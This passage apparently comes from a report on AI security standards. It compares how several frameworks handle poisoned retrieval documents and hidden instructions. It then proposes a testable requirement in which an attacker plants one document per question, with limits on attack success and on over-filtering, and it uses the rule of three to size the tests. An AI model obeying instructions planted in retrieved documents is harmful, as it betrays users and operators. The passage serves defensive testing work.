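| FINOS controls | Yes | Yes | In the aim, but not in the ingestion requirement | Input filtering, plus checks before storage | No |
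| HITRUST draft | Yes | Yes | Not specifically | Not specifically | No, only a count of reviews |
| Article 15 | Yes | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably | No |
| CEN and CENELEC draft | Yes | Yes | Yes, for hidden instructions | Yes, for hidden instructions | Sections on tests and acceptance criteria, not yet final |

A measurable requirement would have to specify the attack as well as the result. For example, it could allow an attacker who knows how the filter works to plant one document per question. The application would pass if the attack succeeded on no more than 5% of questions and the filter removed no more than 1% of clean passages. Without the second limit, the application could pass even if the filter removed almost everything.

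The requirement would also need a minimum number of tests. If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the highest success rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about

3 ÷ n

Many of the experiments described earlier used 100 questions. If no attack succeeds on any of the 100, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 3%. An operator would need about 3,000 questions with no successful attacks to show a rate below 0.1%. These figures apply only to the kind of attack tested, so the operator would have to repeat the tests when attackers develop a new method.
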